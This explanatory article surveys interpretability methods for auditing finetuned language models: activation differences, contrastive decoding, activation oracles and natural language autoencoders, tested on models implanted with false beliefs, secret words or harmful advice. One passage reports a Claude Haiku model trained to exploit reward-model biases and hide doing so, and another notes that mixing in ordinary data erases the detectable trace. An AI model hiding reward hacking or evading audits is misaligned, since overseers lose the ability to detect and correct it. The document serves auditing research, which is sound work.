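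They also steered the finetuned model by adding the average difference to its activations while it answered unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. This exaggerates whatever finetuning changed. Another language model searched for the strongest steering that still produced coherent text.

Finally, the researchers gave the words and the steered answers to an agent, a version of GPT-5 that proposed what the finetuning had been about. The agent could test its proposals by sending a few prompts to both models. A separate language model, which was given the right answer, graded the agent's final description from 1 to 5.

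The study covered 33 model organisms (models trained to have a known belief or behaviour), built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were finetuned on documents asserting false claims, using the synthetic documents method of Slocum and colleagues. The others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word, or had developed a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers. For the false-claim models, a grade of 2 required the agent to identify the topic, and higher grades required it to identify specific false facts.

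| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences was therefore more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject and, by the researchers' calculation, over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The second ratio is less certain than it sounds, because the agent without activation differences almost never found the details, and 1 per cent of 165 runs (five for each of 33 models) would be only one or two successes. The row with no prompts is more impressive for detecting hidden beliefs, since that agent usually identified the subject without asking the model any questions of its own.

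### Finding cakes but not the temperature

One of the models had learned several false facts about baking, including that cakes should bake at 450°F. For the version based on Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope's top words included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke, it began to describe a way to bake a cake. The agent concluded that finetuning had taught the model technical culinary instruction and scientific cooking terms, and this conclusion received a grade of 3.

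A tester would learn from this to look at baking, but not that the model had the temperature wrong. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter grading scheme for the same 20 false-claim models, with a maximum score of 2 for vocabulary from the right subject. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 and scored 2 on this cake model.

An open search that finds only the topic of a false belief is still very useful, because it makes an impossibly large screening task manageable. If the topic is baking, the tester can write a few dozen questions about it, including indirect ones such as how to program a smart oven, and compare the model's answers with cookbooks.

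But the trace may have little to do with belief. Minder and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cake-related text. To test this, they took the part of each activation that lay along the average difference and reset it to the original model's value. The finetuned models then got worse at predicting the training documents, but two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. If this explanation is right, thousands of accurate documents about cakes should leave a similar trace, and the method would flag a model that had learned only true things about baking.

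### Limits of the comparison

The comparison requires an earlier version of the model, but it doesn't have to be the one from just before the finetuning. Minder and colleagues also compared finetuned chat models with the pretrained models that the chat models were built from, and the agent did about as well. If a model learned a myth during pretraining, however, there may be no earlier version to use.

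Mixing ordinary text into the training data also removes most of the trace. One ordinary document for every ten about the false claim weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2. The false beliefs weakened too, most clearly in Llama, but in Qwen and Gemma they weakened much less than the trace did. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe uses the same equal mixture and still produces beliefs that survive many challenges. A model can therefore hold a false belief that this method would probably miss. Finetuning on broad conversational data also left little or no detectable trace, so the method is best suited to narrow finetuning on one subject.

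### Recovering the claim from output probabilities

Brzozowski and colleagues recovered many of the false facts themselves without looking at activations. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, compares the two models' probabilities for each next token. It leaves out the formatting that marks a conversation, starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", and chooses each token using the score

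(1 + β) · log p(finetuned) − β · log p(original)

With β = 1, this is equivalent to squaring the finetuned model's probability and dividing by the original model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the finetuned model gives "350" a probability of 0.35 and "450" a probability of 0.30, while the original gives them 0.60 and 0.02. The true temperature is still slightly more probable in the finetuned model. But "350" scores 0.35² / 0.60 = 0.20 and "450" scores 0.30² / 0.02 = 4.5, so between the two, the method would choose "450" about 96 per cent of the time. The method also excludes tokens with a very low probability in the finetuned model, because dividing by a tiny original probability could otherwise favour nonsense.

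An agent read 50 texts produced in this way and described what the model had learned. Its descriptions scored an average of at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of the 20 models, and scored higher than those from the Activation Difference Lens for 19. Both methods failed on the other model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the cake claims. The cake claims were the hardest overall, perhaps because they depend on exact temperatures and proportions.

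These results weaken the case that open search needs activations. They also show that a method can recover things that are not beliefs. The generated texts often mentioned a Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in some, and a drug regulator or an expert on Roman concrete in others. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her. On four of the five subjects, she appeared in between 25 and 56 per cent of those documents. An auditor who found her name could infer that the documents were probably machine-written, but not which of their claims the model believes.

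Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a small add-on that makes a finetuned model describe how finetuning changed it. They report accurate descriptions of hidden behaviours and newly learned knowledge. This method also covers only changes from finetuning, so it doesn't address myths learned in pretraining.

### Asking questions about activations

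Researchers can use an activation oracle to interpret a single model's activations without an earlier version for comparison. The oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens, then added a question such as "Is this statement true?" They trained oracles on about a million examples, which included answering questions about a model's instructions, identifying whether a text had some property, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

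The test closest to implanted misinformation used 100 invented people. The researchers finetuned models on 500 biographies and interviews about each person, with details such as their favourite food and country of origin. They then gave a model only the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the oracle about the person. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The prompt contained only a name, so the correct answers could not have come from it. But the open models themselves answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so asking them directly would have worked far better.

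Oracles have a clearer advantage when a model withholds information. Karvonen and colleagues tested models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But on one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method that used only the model's outputs did better.

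Testers can ask an oracle broader questions than they can ask a probe. For example, they can ask what somebody's favourite food is without having to guess "pizza". But they still have to choose the question and the text that produces the activations. An oracle that reads activations from a conversation about tax law is unlikely to reveal a false belief about ovens.

### Descriptions that nobody asked for

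A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a specific question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original activation and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

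The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the reconstructions) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To make them readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

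The autoencoder's descriptions can reveal a mistake that nobody suspected. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, and suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The mistake was about a user instead of a fact about the world, and the odd answers had already shown that something was wrong, but the researchers didn't need to guess the explanation before looking.

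A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent then had to find the cause of the model's strange behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an autoencoder and without the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name.

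This is probably the best evidence that such a method can find an implanted falsehood when it isn't given the subject, although the agent failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The researchers built the autoencoder from the retrained model, so the verbalizer's descriptions might sometimes have come from what that model had learned about the invented study instead of from the activation. The results also depended on the layer, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

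*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can reveal knowledge that the model doesn't report. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With nearly every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model might make some of these descriptions unnecessary.

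Bazzani and Mossing also used the descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is similar to asking whether a model believes a user's false claim or is just going along with it. Performance improved only during the first 100 rounds of training, and better autoencoder designs didn't help much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about how the model would have answered without the hint.

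Researchers can also apply these tools to the difference between two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three models finetuned to give harmful advice. The average grades were 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, 3.18 for an activation oracle, 2.67 for an autoencoder and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with the style of a text, such as "blog-style article", and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, so the agent reading them tended to overlook it.

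### Telling a true reading from an invented one

Oracles and verbalizers are language models and can make things up. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often gave answers too vague to check, or confidently invented details when pressed for them. An oracle can also appear to succeed by inferring the nearby text from the activation and answering from that, or by using its own general knowledge. In a search for misinformation, general knowledge could hide the error. For example, an oracle built from the original model might give the correct baking temperature for cakes, 350°F, even when the finetuned model's activations indicate 450°F.

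One check is to ask the same question several times and keep the answer only if most of the replies agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for secret words, and 46.6 per cent of its answers were right. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3 per cent, but left only 19.4 per cent of cases. In 100 cases, a tester would keep about 19 answers, of which about 18 would be right, and discard roughly 28 other correct ones. That may suit someone who wants a short list of reliable leads, but not someone who wants to find every false belief.

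Agreement doesn't help if the tool makes the same mistake each time. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that their autoencoder often mentioned "book" whichever secret word a model was hiding. For the model whose secret really was "book", this looked like a success. They discovered the problem by checking how often each secret word appeared in the descriptions for the other models. A tester who finds "450°F" in a description should check whether it also appears in descriptions for models never trained on the false cake documents.

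Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a statement in a description is true. They could check only statements about the text the model was reading, not statements about what the model was thinking. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and broad themes were right more often than specific details. For example, a description might correctly mention Korean historical records but name a source that the text never mentioned. Removing a true statement also tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not reliably enough to judge individual statements.

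The descriptions are less reliable about details than about themes, which is a serious problem in a search for misinformation. A tester who knows that an activation concerns baking still doesn't know whether the model has a false belief about the temperature. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false statements in the descriptions by having another language model reward accurate statements near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

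Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. For example, "the claim that vaccines cause autism" could help identify an activation whether the model accepts the claim or recognises it as a myth. Finding the claim in a description therefore gives the tester something to investigate, but doesn't show that the model believes it.

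Changing the activation is a stronger test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. They then edited the autoencoder's description, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice, but argue that the activation might represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs instead of a belief.

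When the training data is available, searching it can be simpler. In the audit of the model trained on the invented Oxford study, agents that could search only the pretraining documents often found the study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no added advantage. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they wrongly expected the cause to be there and spent most of their time searching that data.
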